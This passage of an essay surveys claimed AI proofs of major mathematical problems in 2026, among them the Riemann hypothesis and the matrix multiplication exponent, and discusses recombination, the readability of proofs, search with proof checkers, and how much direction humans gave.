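operations, for some constant c. A fixed power nᵃ equals exp(a log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds a log n whatever a is.

Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), thinks the two proofs use similar techniques. Both involve some highly non-trivial "compression" and end with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century method that constructs an object to differ from every item on a list. He calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, the elaborate research programme that Ketan Mulmuley designed for a closely related question. The proofs may be similar because both models learned from the same literature, or because this route is natural once someone thinks of the compression step.

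On 24 November OpenAI also settled how fast a computer can multiply two n × n matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. He had not expected proving that it is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. In both this problem and the unit distance problem, a model that repeated common expert opinion would have given the wrong answer.

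### Known tools, unreadable proofs and unpublished work

A sceptic can describe all of these results as recombinations of known tools, and for the unit distance problem that seems largely right. But the description is informative only if it includes the size of the pieces, as with pictures made from training patches. Every Lean proof recombines the same few logical rules. The unit distance proof combines whole theorems and techniques, which is also how human mathematicians mostly build proofs. The sceptic can still distinguish such proofs from work that creates a new theory, which Litt says well-known open problems usually require.

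The model probably recalled some parts of the proof. Wang thinks the model's written reasoning indicates that it used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Wood notes that the model's paper did not cite closely related ideas. Readers would assume that a human author who left them out did not know about them, but a model is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work.

Recombination is harder to assess in a proof that nobody can read. De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, so that anyone with enough training could check one without trusting somebody else. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow replies to complaints about OpenAI's writing that early human proofs were often unreadable too. As a student he checked every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad and still had no intuition for it. He understood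 the result only years later, after helping to find a simpler proof. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis became readable in the same way, though within weeks. The Riemann proof is much longer, and Aaronson expects it to take years to become readable.

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari, writing as Persiflage in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), disagrees. He asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away, and says that a proof can now exist before its author understands it.

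Unpublished human work would be a more serious problem, because a model might have trained on a proof that most mathematicians had never seen. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Vakil wrote that it was entirely human work and that Conrad had been studying it for months. None of these accounts suggests that Claude had access to the draft, and Calegari describes Masullo's argument as completely different. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo himself considers the draft far from ready and acknowledges problems in it. Unpublished manuscripts are even less likely to explain hundreds of results across most of mathematics.

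### Search, checking and human direction

The announced proofs come from a much larger number of attempts. The table gives figures from Quanta Magazine and from Leech and colleagues. It also includes a second-hand rumour, from Persiflage's *OpenAI, updated* (2026), about the August results.

| Attempt in 2026 | Problems tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 |
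| OpenAI, August (rumoured) | about 500 | 10 |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | 372, some only in part |

Wood warns that a published success leaves out the times when AI wrongly claimed to have a proof. This is a good reason not to trust an unchecked proof, but choosing the successes from 4,000 attempts can't explain why any of them succeeded. Calegari, borrowing an analogy from Litt, compares Alpöge to someone who finds a proof in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library of every possible book, though he later agreed with a reader that this understates Alpöge's part. With 30 symbols, a single page of 2,000 characters can take about 10²⁹⁵⁰ forms. No computer could find even a one-page proof by trying them all, so the model must have learned to narrow the search.

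A proof checker makes very long proofs possible, though it supplies no ideas. If each of the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the whole proof would have only about a one-in-36-million chance of being free of errors. A checker also gives a system reliable feedback on its attempts, as the result of a game does for AlphaZero. Yates compares the Riemann proof to AlphaGo's move 37 in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Proof checkers contributed less to the unit distance proof, because the model generated it in one go, with no special program to guide its search, and people checked it afterwards.

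The amount of human direction varied even more. Gowers says the model solved the unit distance problem without human intervention after being given it. Most of the October results came from a single prompt. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't check what most of the prompts contained. Alpöge, by contrast, guided Claude for months. Calegari doesn't know how to judge Alpöge's contribution, and suspects that both his skill and his access to better models and more computing power mattered.

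Even a short prompt can help. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make it treat the problem as easier than it was. This encouraged the model to keep trying without giving it any mathematics.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds minimum spanning trees in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Finding such an algorithm had been a major open problem for decades. Aaronson quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal human intellectual intervention. The three researchers checked the ideas and then simplified the presentation.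 Their account is some of the clearest evidence about who supplied the ideas in an AI proof, and it is easier to believe because they had an incentive to claim more of the credit.
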